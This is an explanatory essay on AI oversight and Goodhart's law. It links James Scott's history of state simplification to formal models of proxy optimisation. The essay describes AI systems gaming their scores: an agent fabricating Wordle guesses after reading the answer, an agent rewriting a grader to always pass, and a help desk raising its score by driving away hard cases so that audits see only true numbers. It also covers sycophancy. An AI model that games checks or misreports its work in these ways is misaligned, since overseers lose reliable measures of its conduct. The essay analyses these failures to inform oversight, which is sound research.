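# AI Oversight and the Risk of Reshaping the World to Be Measurable

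## What it means to reshape the world to fit a measure

AI oversight means judging what an AI system does and correcting it when it does badly. Some overseers read a system's outputs one by one, but there are usually far too many, so most oversight relies on numbers such as test scores, error rates, complaint counts, or the reward a system collects during training. These numbers can improve because the system got better at its job, or because somebody, or the system itself, changed the thing being measured to make a good score easier to get. An AI system under steady pressure to produce good numbers might do this by making its surroundings tidier and easier to count, while leaving the people in them no better off, or worse off.

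### Oversight and its proxies

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce risk. They judge it by whether harms become rarer and less severe. They describe layers of oversight that work at different speeds. In a hospital that uses AI to draft reports on scans, a radiologist corrects a faulty report on the spot, a system designer watches for a slow drift in accuracy across many scans, and a compliance officer can order retraining based on feedback from patients. Overseers further from the patient rely more on totals and rates. In a wider sense, oversight also includes automatic checks and the scoring used to train a system. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and shifts towards those that earned more reward.

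Nobody can score "a helpful answer" or "good care" directly, so overseers score a proxy, which is something related that they can measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy as a lossy compression of everything developers want into one number, so very different behaviour can get the same score. For example, a weak grader may give a sound proof and a fabricated one equal marks. Anything that matters to the outcome but is not part of the score is an unmeasured feature.

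The economist Charles Goodhart gave the best-known warning about proxies in 1975, when writing about British monetary policy: a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in force when the data was collected. For example, quick replies may go with good service until an employer starts paying for quick replies, and then staff will send quick, useless ones.

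*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures by mechanism. Selecting the top scorers also selects for luck, so their real quality falls short of their scores. When a measure is pushed to values nobody has seen before, its old relationship to the goal may not hold. Other people with their own goals may exploit the measure once they know about it. The overseer's own action can also break the link between measure and goal, as when a planner fills a windy site with windmills and changes the wind that made the site attractive. This last case is the closest to reshaping the world to fit a measure, because the wind gauge stays accurate while the wind itself changes.

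The psychologist Donald Campbell warned that when a social indicator is used heavily, people are tempted to corrupt it, and it tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Those processes can be distorted even while the figures stay accurate.

When a school teaches to the test, teachers have to study the exam and rewrite their lessons. But *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that an AI system's test results can feed straight into the reward it learns from, so the system adapts with no person in between.

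### Two meanings of legibility

Legibility is how easily an outside overseer can read, count and compare what is going on. The term comes from *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott's book about large state plans that failed. Scott compares state records to abridged maps that show only the slice of society that interested officials, and argues that states with enough power used such maps to remake much of what the maps depicted. The political theorist Jacob Levy (2010) writes that Scott's planners reshape the social world, sometimes breaking it, "to make it more knowable".

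AI researchers use the word "legibility" differently. Many current AI models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers want to know whether people can read it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) counts reasoning as legible if a typical person can follow it unaided, even if the reasoning is confused or wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists legibility in roughly this sense among its principles for managing AI agents. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) report signs that legibility is weakening in the newest models.

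Making an AI system's reasoning readable is different from reshaping the world to fit a measure. An AI system could turn a clinic into a place that treats only conditions with a billing code, or leave the clinic as it was, whether or not anyone can follow its reasoning. Readable reasoning does help with the problem, because a plan to get rid of awkward patients might show up in the text.

### Three ways to raise a score without doing better

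The crudest way to reshape the world to fit a measure is to make a false report. *RH-Detect* (2026) is a collection of 92,761 examples for testing whether monitors can catch AI systems gaming their scores. In one example, an agent playing the word game Wordle read the answer from a file, then made up a plausible series of guesses to explain how it won.

Tampering means interfering with the instrument, test or record that produces the score. In another example from *RH-Detect*, an agent that can edit the program checking its answers replaces the check with one that always passes. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish interference with the function that computes the reward from interference with that function's inputs. An agent that rewrites the grader interferes with the function, while one that holds a picture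 of a clean room in front of the grader's camera interferes with the inputs. People also tamper with tests. In the case that Issues in Science and Technology recounts, Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. The readings were accurate during the test but useless for judging the car's emissions on the road.

Simplification changes the thing being measured and leaves the report and the instrument as they were. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a content recommender scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. Its score can improve if it predicts better, or if its users become more predictable, either because their interests change or because the hard-to-predict ones leave. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023)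 calls the first route learning, which means doing well under present conditions, and the second steering, which means moving the population to where doing well is easier. Simplification can involve removing awkward cases or making the cases more alike so that one count fits them all.

Simplification is the hardest of the three to spot. An auditor who checks reports against what happened will catch the invented Wordle guesses, and one who inspects the grader will find the line that always passes. Neither audit detects simplification, because every reported number is true.

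Researchers often call all such behaviour reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, describe a home robot that is told to minimise visible clutter and might stuff things into the wrong cabinets and under tables. An accurate camera would then show no clutter. The term is broad enough to hide important differences, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, warns against combining the different mechanisms of reward hacking into one rate. The survey lists exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests, manipulating the environment in which a program runs, and neglecting quality that nobody measures. Wang and colleagues' four-level scheme runs from padding answers to rewriting tests and logs. Neither list has a separate category for changing the people or cases being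 measured. A low rate of reward hacking in these categories is therefore weak evidence for or against simplification.

The three ways also don't cover every misleading score. A score can rise by luck, or because effort moved from unmeasured work to measured work. A good deal of simplification probably starts with that shift in effort, because the unmeasured work shrinks and the measure gradually leaves less out.

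### An invented help desk

Suppose an AI system runs a help desk that gets 1,000 queries a week, each from a different person. It resolves 95% of the 800 easy queries and 40% of the 200 hard ones. Its score is the share of all queries resolved, which is 84%.

Two changes are possible. Option A improves the AI's answers to hard queries so that it resolves half of them. Option B leaves the answers unchanged but makes people with hard queries fill in a long form before they reach the desk, and half of those people give up at the form.

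| | Now | Option A: better answers | Option B: a long form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries that reach the desk | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Easy queries resolved | 760 of 800 | 760 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| Hard queries resolved | 80 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 40 of 100 |
| Score | 84% | 86% | 88.9% |
| People helped | 840 | 860 | 800 |

Option B scores almost three points higher than Option A but helps 60 fewer people. Under Option B the AI has not improved at anything, since it still resolves 95% of easy queries and 40% of hard ones. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, Option A's two-point gain comes entirely from learning, while Option B's gain of nearly five points comes entirely from steering. To match through better answers alone what Option B achieves with one form, the AI would have to resolve about 129 of the 200 hard queries, a success rate of 64%.

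Removing any group that does worse than average raises the average. The incentive also continues after half the people with hard queries have given up. If all of them gave up, the desk would score 95%, its highest score, but would help only 760 people that week, its lowest number.

This can happen without malice. A manager who tried each option for a week and kept the one with the higher score would choose the form, and a training process that rewarded the same score would lead to the same result. An auditor would find 900 queries, 800 of them properly resolved, and no errors, but would find no queries from the hundred people who gave up. A careful overseer might notice that the desk had become quieter, but that would also happen if the product had become easier to use.

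A hundred hard queries could also disappear without a form, because the AI wrote a help page that answers them. The log would still show 900 queries, with 800 (88.9%) resolved, but 900 people would have what they came for, 800 from the desk and 100 from the page. The desk's own records would be no different from those for the week of the form. Counting the people the desk helped wouldn't reveal the difference either, because that count falls from 840 to 800 in both cases.

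### When a simpler world is a better one

Many changes that make the world easier to score are good. Street addresses let a stranger find a house without asking the neighbours. The standard shipping container lets a port move goods between ship, train and lorry without unpacking them. *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Scott, Cato Unbound, 2010) gives the example of a Connecticut road with a different local name at each end, which an ambulance can find because the state also calls it Route 77. Scott regards such simplifications as "vital to the maintenance of our welfare and freedom", though they are also useful to despots.

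The help page and the form differ in whether a fully informed overseer would endorse the change, knowing what it did to everyone it affected, including those who dropped out of the count. Such an overseer would keep the help page and scrap the form. Most people would say the container passes this test too, although it eliminated a great deal of dock work, so a change can pass even if some people lose. Krueger and colleagues make a similar distinction. A system that warns drivers of imminent collisions changes its own data by preventing the crashes it predicts, but nobody minds because it was meant to reduce crashes.

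The test works only if the overseer has the aim that the score stood for, which at the help desk is getting people's problems solved. A tax office, for example, might know everything about a reform that ruins a village and still endorse it. Full information must also include later effects, since the uniform forests that Scott describes looked like a success for nearly a century.

A worse difficulty, which Krueger and colleagues note, is that a system trained on human feedback could do better by changing what people want so that they are easier to please. An overseer whose approval results from that change can't judge it. Asking what the overseer would have endorsed beforehand doesn't settle the matter, because people also change their minds for good reasons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats as unsolved the question of what a person's true goals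 are when preferences are malleable or incomplete. No real overseer is fully informed, either. The test defines harmful simplification, but detecting it is a separate and harder problem.

### The main views

People disagree about how much of this to expect from AI. Those who argue from the history of states think that powerful overseers tend to remake what they govern to suit their records, and that AI could extend this habit to places that no census reached. A similar argument from the mathematics of optimisation holds that if a score leaves out something that matters, a strong enough optimiser may sacrifice it. Writers on catastrophe describe the extreme case, in which every instrument shows success while people lose control of what is happening. Defenders of legibility answer that outsiders need readable records to help anyone or to hold the powerful to account. Others doubt that the trade-off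 will last, and *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) proposes using language models to make cultural context readable to large institutions that have had to rely on standardised metrics. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises nearly the opposite worry, that AI agents will build surroundings that are efficient for one another but too obscure for people to read.

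## The argument from states that simplified what they governed

Governments were reshaping the world to suit their records long before anyone built an AI system, and Scott's book follows several cases in detail.

### The German forest

Scott's model case is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where wood was running short. Felling had degraded many of the old forests of oak, beech, hornbeam and linden. Officials feared that the crown would lose timber income and that peasants without firewood would poach wood. Foresters usually divided a forest into as many plots as a tree took years to mature, then felled one plot a year. But plots of the same size held very different amounts of good timber, so income was hard to predict.

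Between about 1765 and 1800, foresters learned to measure how much wood their forests held. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent a line of assistants across a sample plot, each carrying a known number of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They marked every tree with a nail of the matching colour, and subtracting the leftover nails from the starting number gave the number of trees of each size. Mathematicians worked out how much saleable wood a standard tree, or *Normalbaum*, contained at each size, and checked their answers against real trees. The resulting tables let foresters estimate the stock, growth and yield of a whole forest with only a few checks on the ground.

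The tables left out whatever the crown could not sell. Villagers fed leaves to their cattle, made medicines from bark and roots, and grazed animals under the trees. Leaving these uses out did little harm while the tables only described the forest, but foresters then grew forests to suit the tables. They cleared the undergrowth, cut the number of species, often to one, and planted large tracts all at once in straight rows. Real trees came to resemble the *Normalbaum*, and an unskilled crew could manage them by following a few rules.

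For one full crop, the new forests, often of fast-growing Norway spruce, reversed the decline in the wood supply and brought in more money. A crop could take eighty years to mature, so a forester could see good figures for a whole career. Peasants lost their grazing, fodder and medicines immediately, but the foresters' tables didn't record those losses.

The second crop of spruce grew less well than the first. The forester Richard Plochmann, whom Scott quotes, put the loss at 20 to 30% of production over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first spruces had sent their roots down channels left by the old hardwoods and fed on the mild humus those trees had made. By the second generation the soil had packed down and the roots stayed near the surface. Spruce needles rot slowly, and they formed an acid layer that leached the soil. Foresters had also removed the dead wood that sheltered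 insects, birds and mammals, which help to build soil. Spruce pests multiplied where nothing else grew, and storms flattened stands of trees that were all the same age. The first crop's figures were accurate, but the trees were using up soil that the old forest had built.

German foresters noticed the damage and tried to repair it piece by piece, while they kept planting a single species. They put up nest boxes for birds that had lived in hollow trees, brought back several species of spider, and raised ant colonies for schoolchildren to look after.

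Scott acknowledges in his notes that the history is more complicated than this. Foresters first planted spruce to revive woods already damaged by overuse, so the plantations did not simply replace healthy old forest. Plochmann's figure compares later spruce crops with the first one, and doesn't show that a mixed forest would have yielded more timber. Some foresters also saw the risk. A rival German school argued for mixed woods that reseeded themselves, and by the 1880s foresters were warning that single-species planting brought disease and poor soil.

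Scott answers that officials took from this mixed tradition whatever best served revenue and control. In 1868 Dietrich Brandes, the German head of colonial India's forests, proposed community forests alongside the state's production forests, and British administrators vetoed the community ones. These details suggest that foresters knew several methods and the one with the best short-run figures was chosen, which weakens the idea that foresters were unaware of anything their tables left out. Choosing a method by its short-run figures is also closer to how an AI system learns from a score.

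### Names, maps and windows

States have simplified people's names in much the same way. In 1849 Narciso Claveria, the Spanish governor of the Philippines, ordered everyone to take a permanent surname from an official catalogue. Each town received a few pages of it, so in some towns most surnames still begin with the same letter. Claveria expected a register costing 20,000 pesos to bring in at least 100,000 pesos a year. He also declared that any document using another surname would be void. But clerks rarely wrote the old names beside the new ones, so officials struggled to trace property and tax payments from before the change.

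Land maps made for tax collectors could change who owned the land. Under British rule in India, the people who paid the land tax became full owners, with rights to sell and bequeath that nobody had held before. Millions of cultivators, tenants and labourers lost their customary rights to the land and its produce.

From the 1790s until 1917, the French government taxed houses by counting their doors and windows, so assessors didn't have to go inside to measure. The count was a good guide to a house's size until peasants began to build and alter their homes to have as few openings as possible. The residents made these changes themselves, without any official redesigning their houses, and the count of openings stayed accurate throughout. Scott writes that the effects on rural health lasted for more than a century.

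The historian Theodore Porter wrote, in a passage Scott quotes, that "society must be remade before it can be the object of quantification." A ministry can't add up harvests, for example, while every village uses its own bushel. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Porter argues that quantitative methods work best where their users can remake the world to fit them. Offices also have a strong reason to prefer a standard measure to a more accurate one, because a careful local judgement is of little use if nobody can repeat it elsewhere. Even trained coders at France's statistics office disagreed on up to a fifth of occupational categories.

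Porter also explains why institutions want such measures. When the public suspects experts of serving themselves, officials turn to mechanical rules because such rules look impartial. People who oversee AI have a similar motive. If they can't trust a system's account of its own work, they will want a number that doesn't depend on that account.

### Tanzania's planned villages

Scott also examines Soviet collectivisation and Tanzania's forced resettlement, which was far less brutal but is more useful for thinking about AI. President Julius Nyerere wanted scattered farming families to move into *ujamaa* villages, socialist cooperatives where the state could provide schools, clinics, clean water and eventually tractors. At first he insisted that people join by choice, but the results disappointed him, and in December 1973 he made village living compulsory. Officials loaded families and their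 belongings onto lorries, and burned many of the old houses so that nobody could go back. They told people they would get famine relief only if they moved peacefully.

Officials liked to put villages along main roads, where they could easily reach and inspect them. About 60% of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unsuited to permanent farming, so people had to walk long distances to usable plots. Some had left land where their crops relied on yearly floods. Crowding often helped cholera and cattle disease spread. Agricultural officers wanted each field planted with a single crop in straight rows, although coffee growers had often planted bananas and beans among their bushes.

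Tanzania had to import huge amounts of food between 1973 and 1975. After two poor years, a drought had halved a harvest, and Scott accepts that it is hard to say how much of the shortage the resettlement caused.

Nyerere followed the campaign largely through statistics. By his count, two million people lived in villages in 1973, nine million in June 1975 and thirteen million soon after. He had imagined villages whose people chose to move there and ran their own affairs, but a few truckloads of angry families left beside surveyors' stakes also counted as a village. Regions competed for the best figures. One official dropped his plan to resettle people selectively when he heard that another region had almost finished. Officials sometimes had a house taken apart and moved fifty feet to line it up with the others, which made surveying easier and pleased inspectors. In Tanga, some put up sham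 villages for a visit by Nyerere and dismantled them afterwards.

Fifteen villages in the remote south-west had already done much of what Nyerere originally asked for. Local activists had started them from 1960, and one had a school and a milling cooperative that its neighbours envied. When officials ordered each family to grow an acre of tobacco, which the villagers thought unprofitable, they protested through their association. The ruling party banned the association in 1968 and seized its assets.

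### Know-how that no record holds

Scott argues that planners failed in such cases because they shut out local practical knowledge, which he calls mētis. His clearest example is the harbour pilot. A captain who can cross an ocean by general rules of navigation still hands over the ship near port, because the pilot knows that harbour's currents, sandbars and winds. Much of this knowledge would be useless in another harbour. A pilot could write some of it down as rules of thumb, but knowing when to apply them takes practice.

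Official schemes often survive only because people use such knowledge to work around them. When workers follow every rule to the letter, as they do in a work-to-rule strike, production nearly stops. Scott describes two East German factories that depended on two fairly junior employees whose jobs did not appear on the official chart. One improvised repairs to old machinery, and the other drove around the country bartering soap powder, wine and other goods for spare parts.

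Scott notes that local knowledge often goes with domination and monopoly. He advises planners to take small steps, prefer changes they can undo, expect surprises, and assume that the people involved will later find ways to improve the plan.

### When simplification ends in disaster

Scott argues that a full-scale disaster requires four things at once. The first is administrative ordering, such as surveys, registers and standard units, which he regards as an ordinary tool of government. The second is what he calls high modernism, a faith that experts can redesign society scientifically, often combined with a taste for straight lines and tidy layouts. The third is an authoritarian state willing to force the design on people, and the fourth is a society too weak to resist, perhaps after a war, a revolution or colonial rule. The book's third chapter, *Authoritarian High Modernism*, lists three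 elements because it combines the first two.

Force is central to the argument. *High Modernism and Expert Knowledge* (2010) reads Scott's book as "fundamentally anti-authoritarian" and not as an attack on science. Scott writes that high-modernist ideas could lead to useful reform where planners had to bargain with organised citizens. He concedes that a state able to count and find its people can also vaccinate them and catch epidemics early. In 1941 the statistics office of Nazi-occupied Amsterdam used a very thorough population register to map where the city's Jews lived, with one dot for every ten people. Scott points out that the same information could have been used to feed them.

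A more basic weakness is that Scott set out to explain schemes that failed, so his cases show how simplification can go wrong, but not how often it does. He admits that someone who has found a new way of seeing is tempted to look at everything through it.

### Do markets simplify too?

Several economists and political writers have said that Scott was repeating Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist who argued that central planners could never gather the scattered knowledge people use in their daily decisions. Hayek thought market prices let people act on that knowledge without anyone collecting it. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, calls Scott's book the final stage of the Austrian school's long struggle against central planning. Cato Unbound's *Of Hayek and Rubber Tomatoes* (2010) places it "squarely within the Hayekian intellectual tradition". Levy (2010), in *Letters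 to the Editor*, finds an earlier version of the argument in Adam Smith, who criticised rulers for flattening society so that their policies would meet no resistance.

Scott rejects the label, writing that large companies standardise the world as thoroughly as states do, except that "for capitalists, simplification must pay". Farrell (2007), in *DeLong, Scott and Hayek*, thinks the book contains good reasons for disagreeing with Hayek, but wishes Scott had developed them. According to *Markets and Metis*, Hayek considered the price system indispensable, while Scott thought that capitalist markets also simplify the world in harmful ways.

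The answer matters for AI because private companies build most of the leading systems. If Hayek is right, bad service should eventually cost a company money even when its scores look good. In the invented help desk example, some of the hundred people who gave up on the long form might buy from a competitor next time. But spruce plantations made good profits for decades while the soil got worse, and the peasants who lost their grazing weren't the foresters' customers, so they couldn't put pressure on them by buying elsewhere. Markets may therefore correct simplification quickly when it hurts paying customers, but slowly or never when it hurts other people.

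### Is AI oversight like this?

In most of Scott's cases, the overseer does the simplifying. For example, the foresters who relied on the tables also decided what to plant. With AI, the worry is that the system being overseen will simplify the world for its overseer, who may not want this or even know about it.

The local officials in Tanzania are a closer parallel. They answered to Nyerere, and their careers depended on the figures they sent him. Among them they used all three ways of raising a score without doing better. They overstated how much land the villages farmed in common, which was false reporting, and staged villages for a visit, which was tampering with an inspection. They also actually moved people into rows of houses, and an auditor would have found them living there.

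The parallel has limits. Tanzanian officials could call on police and soldiers, while an AI system has only the powers that its operators give it or that it acquires. The officials also had their own interests, and Scott reports that they tended to drop reforms that would have reduced their power, such as elected village councils. Nyerere had ordered the resettlement himself, so the officials were distorting his plan rather than inventing their own.

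French peasants resemble an AI system in a different way. A simple measure and a steady incentive were enough to make them build houses with fewer windows, without orders or a common plan. However, they changed their own homes and lived with the results, whereas an AI system would mostly change other people's lives.

Better information for the overseer might not solve the problem. Nyerere visited some of the new villages in 1975 and saw houses strung out along a single street for miles. He also learned that officials had used violence and had moved people to places without water. He criticised all this but called the worst cases untypical and continued the resettlement.

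Some automated systems misread people without changing them. Rinehart (2024), in *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*, applies Scott's ideas to online platforms. He cites a 2019 survey that asked Facebook users about the categories the company had assigned them for advertisers. Of those surveyed, 27% felt that the categories misrepresented them, and another 11% had no category. These figures show that Facebook had an inaccurate or incomplete picture of many of its users, but not that it had changed them to fit its categories. Evidence that AI systems misjudge people is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the systems have simplified them.

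AI oversight clearly involves administrative ordering, because overseers have to sort a system's work into categories before they can score it. Whether it involves high-modernist faith is less certain. Some developers may trust their metrics too much, but researchers publish plenty of warnings about them. Training on a score can push an AI system towards simplifying the world even if its designers have no such faith.

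Coercion depends on who runs the system. A shop can't make anyone use its help desk, but someone who needs a state benefit has to deal with whatever system the government uses.

People can often resist, too. Rinehart describes a lawsuit claiming that Facebook's advertising tools let landlords hide housing adverts from people because of their sex, religion or national origin. The company agreed in 2022 to change its advertising services and removed thousands of categories. Tanzanian farmers resisted by running away, smuggling and working slowly, and Scott thinks this made the resettlement much less destructive.

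But people can only resist a change they notice. Tanzanian farmers knew that officials had moved them, whereas the people who gave up at the help desk's form don't know about one another, and each may have thought the form was just tedious. This kind of harm doesn't require an army or a grand plan. Going by Scott's four conditions, AI oversight is more likely to produce something like the French window tax than Tanzania's villages, at least while people can leave or challenge the services that AI systems run.

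## Two ways a score can reward a simpler world

Economists and computer scientists have mathematically modeled how an agent behaves under steady pressure from a simple measure, such as the French window tax. In these models, an agent can raise its score by simplifying the world in two ways. It can take resources away from whatever the score leaves out, or change which people and cases the score covers.

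### Running down what the score leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) represent the world as a list of numbers, each measuring how much there is of a feature that a person cares about. The person always prefers more of each feature, but resources are limited, so beyond some point one feature can rise only if another falls. Each feature also has a minimum level. The person gives an AI agent a score that counts only some of the features, because nobody could list them all. The agent then changes the world step by step to raise that score.

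Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every unmeasured feature ends at its floor. Suppose the agent has reached the highest possible score while some unmeasured feature is still above its floor. Lowering that feature slightly would free some resources without changing the score. The agent could then use those resources to improve a measured feature and score more, so the original score wasn't the highest possible.

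Their example is a content recommender with four features: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four numbers, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best outcome is five of each, for a total of 20. If the score counts only revenue and engagement quality, the agent raises those two to about 7.1 each and cuts the others to zero, for a total of about 14. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted this case, the total value rose at first, levelled off and then fell. They tried every pair of features as the score, and each time the total ended below where it began.

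In the final state, the score captures everything that still varies, because every unmeasured feature is at its minimum. If an auditor objected that the score ignored diversity, there would be no diversity left to measure. In the same way, the foresters' tables described the German forests more fully as the undergrowth and other species disappeared.

The proof assumes that every feature uses resources, so cutting one always frees something for another. In practice, many unmeasured things support the measured ones. A help desk's score may not count careful notes on old queries, but if the notes help resolve new ones, an agent that stopped keeping them would lower its score. This protection depends on how quickly the loss affects the score, and in the spruce plantations that took a full crop of trees.

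### A worked example

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth works through a case with two features, which could be happiness (x) and beauty (y). The true value is x + y. Neither feature can fall below zero, and resources impose the limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature uses twice the resources of the one before. The best state has about 3.32 of each feature, for a true value of about 6.64. The score counts x alone, perhaps because beauty is hard to measure. It is highest when x is about 4.25 and y is zero, where the true value is only about 4.25.

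A world that starts with three of each is worth 6, so maximising the score loses about 1.75. The theorem holds whatever route the agent takes, and the table shows one possible route.

| Stage | x (the score) | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Agent has used up the spare resources | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Agent has traded away one unit of y | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Score at its highest | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

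At first the score and the true value rise together, so an overseer who compared them would conclude that the score worked well. After that, every gain in x reduces y, and the loss of y per unit of x keeps growing. The last quarter-unit gain in x reduces y by two units.

If the world starts with two of each, it is worth 4, and maximising the score raises that to 4.25. Maximising a poor score can therefore still be better than doing nothing. But if the agent took a similar route, this world would also pass through the state worth 6, and the agent would then lose most of the gain.

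### When maximising the score is worse than doing nothing

To show that the damage can be severe, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. Roughly, it means that pushing the world ever further in any direction eventually either breaks the resource limit or makes things worse than any given level. It tends to hold when each additional unit of a feature adds less value or uses more resources than the last. Given compactness, they prove that maximising the score can lead to an arbitrarily bad outcome, provided that an unmeasured feature can fall low enough. If beauty in the example above could fall to −10, the agent would lower it that far just to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and the total would drop to about −5.7.

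Neth rejects compactness as an explanation of the harm for two reasons. It is too weak, because it holds in the two-feature example even though maximising the score improves the world that starts with two of each feature. The floor at zero limits the damage there. Compactness is also too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. If the value x + y were compressed onto a scale from 0 to 1, for instance, compactness would fail, but the agent would still trade away all the beauty and miss the best state.

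Neth proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible state keeps at least one unmeasured feature above its floor. Maximising the score drives all unmeasured features to their floors, so it can't then lead to a best state. Actual Balance holds if some unmeasured feature is above its floor now, and every achievable state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. Maximising the score then ends in a worse world than doing nothing. Actual Balance holds in the world with three of each, which can be worth at most 4.25 without beauty, but not in the world with two of each.

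Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. It might gain by publishing many more papers that were each slightly less significant. But if its papers had no significance at all, no number of them would make up for it.

Whether Actual Balance holds depends on where the agent is deployed. A crude score is more dangerous in a service that already does many unmeasured things well than in one that is failing at everything. This may partly explain why the first spruce crop did so well, since foresters had often planted it in woods that overuse had already damaged.

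All these results concern the long run and don't show how soon the true value starts to fall. The model also leaves out uncertainty and people who react to what the agent does.

A score can also fail even when it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines scores that give a little credit for a step on the way to the goal. In its main example, reaching the goal earns a large reward but then keeps the agent in a low-reward state for a very long time. Waiting at the intermediate step earns a twentieth of the large reward every time, so an agent that maximises its average score waits there forever. Similarly, a help desk that earned a few points for every polite holding reply might score highest by never closing a query.

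### Why employers often avoid strong incentives

Employers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes how to pay someone who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Its opening example is a plan to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics said teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to drill the basic skills being tested. Economists had usually treated incentive pay as a way to make people work harder, but in a job with several tasks, it also affects how people divide their attention among them.

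Their first proposition concerns a builder renovating a home. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no care is worth nothing. The best contract then pays a fixed price with no bonus for speed. The model assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide it, so the builder divides the time as the homeowner asks. With any bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed pays better than an hour spent on care, so care gets no time.

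The case for rewarding test results is stronger if the tasks support one another, for example if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking.

Real contracts fit the theory fairly well. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that fast-food chains typically gave the managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit incentive to raise sales or profits, while franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales. They argue that franchisees can safely have a strong incentive to sell because they also gain if the restaurant keeps its long-term value. A manager with the same incentive might neglect that value, which is hard to measure. Managers and franchisees differ in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive. But if employers do hold back strong incentives where measures are poor, ordinary jobs will show less of the damage than we would expect from the theory alone.

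Developers who train an AI system by reward can't use a constant reward, the equivalent of a fixed wage, because the system would learn nothing from it. Any care for unmeasured work has to come from something else the system has learned.

### The distortion index

Wang and Huang (2026) adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume four axioms: the quality of work has several dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, the system responds to the evaluation, and the system has finite resources. They then prove that the system puts too little effort into the dimensions the evaluation doesn't cover.

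Their model divides the influences on the system's behaviour into two parts. The score accounts for a share λ, between 0 and 1. The remaining share comes from its designers' real aims, so far as the system has absorbed them. The distortion index compares the weight that a quality gets in the system's behaviour with the weight it deserves:

- For a measured quality, the index is λ × (its weight in the score ÷ its true weight) + (1 − λ).
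- For an unmeasured quality, the index is 1 − λ.

If λ is 0.5, a quality has an index of 1 when the score weights it correctly, 1.5 when the score gives it twice its true weight, and 0.5 when the score ignores it. Wang and Huang use this index to explain sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. People who rate answers may struggle to tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing mistake, so the score gives too much weight to user satisfaction.

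A measured quality can get too much effort even when its index is exactly 1, because the system shifts effort to it from unmeasured qualities. Wang and Huang take an index above 1 to mean too much effort and an index below 1 to mean too little, which is therefore not quite right. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable and each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, but the score weights one correctly and ignores the other. Each should get half the effort. With λ at 0.5, the measured quality gets 80%, although its index is exactly 1, and the total value falls by only about 5%. With λ at 0.9, the measured quality gets 99% and the total value falls by about 23%. The axioms therefore guarantee some distortion, but they don't guarantee that it is serious.

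AI developers can often calculate the weights in a score before they release a system by analysing the scoring program, whereas few employers know their own measures so well. But the developers still have to supply the true weights themselves. The index also doesn't show which unmeasured quality will suffer most, because it has the same value for all of them, and it can't cover a quality that nobody has thought of.

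### More tools, more to check

A fifth axiom concerns AI agents that use several tools, such as a search engine, a calendar and a payment system. Each tool adds at least one thing that can go well or badly. Some fraction of the possible pairs of tools do too, because an agent may get a correct result from one tool and then misuse it in another. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools.

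Suppose developers write one check per tool and a fifth of all pairs of tools interact. Ten tools make 45 pairs, nine of which interact, so there are at least 19 things to check and the developers cover at most 10. A hundred tools make 4,950 pairs, 990 of which interact, so the developers cover at most 100 of 1,090, or about 9%. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They think no developer could increase spending that fast.

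This axiom is the easiest of the five to doubt, because the share of pairs that interact may shrink as agents gain tools. If each tool interacts with five others, regardless of the total number of tools, then ten tools give 35 things to check (10 tools and 25 pairs) and a hundred tools give 350 (100 tools and 250 pairs). One check per tool covers 29% of them in both cases.

One check can also cover many interactions at once, for example by testing whether the agent booked the right flight. An overall grade works if it responds to each quality that matters. Wang and Huang argue that such a grade gives the agent a single number, which can control only one dimension of quality. But in their own model the score is a weighted sum, and there would be no distortion if it gave every quality its true weight. Many graders fail to respond to every quality that matters, but that doesn't follow from the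 grade being one number.

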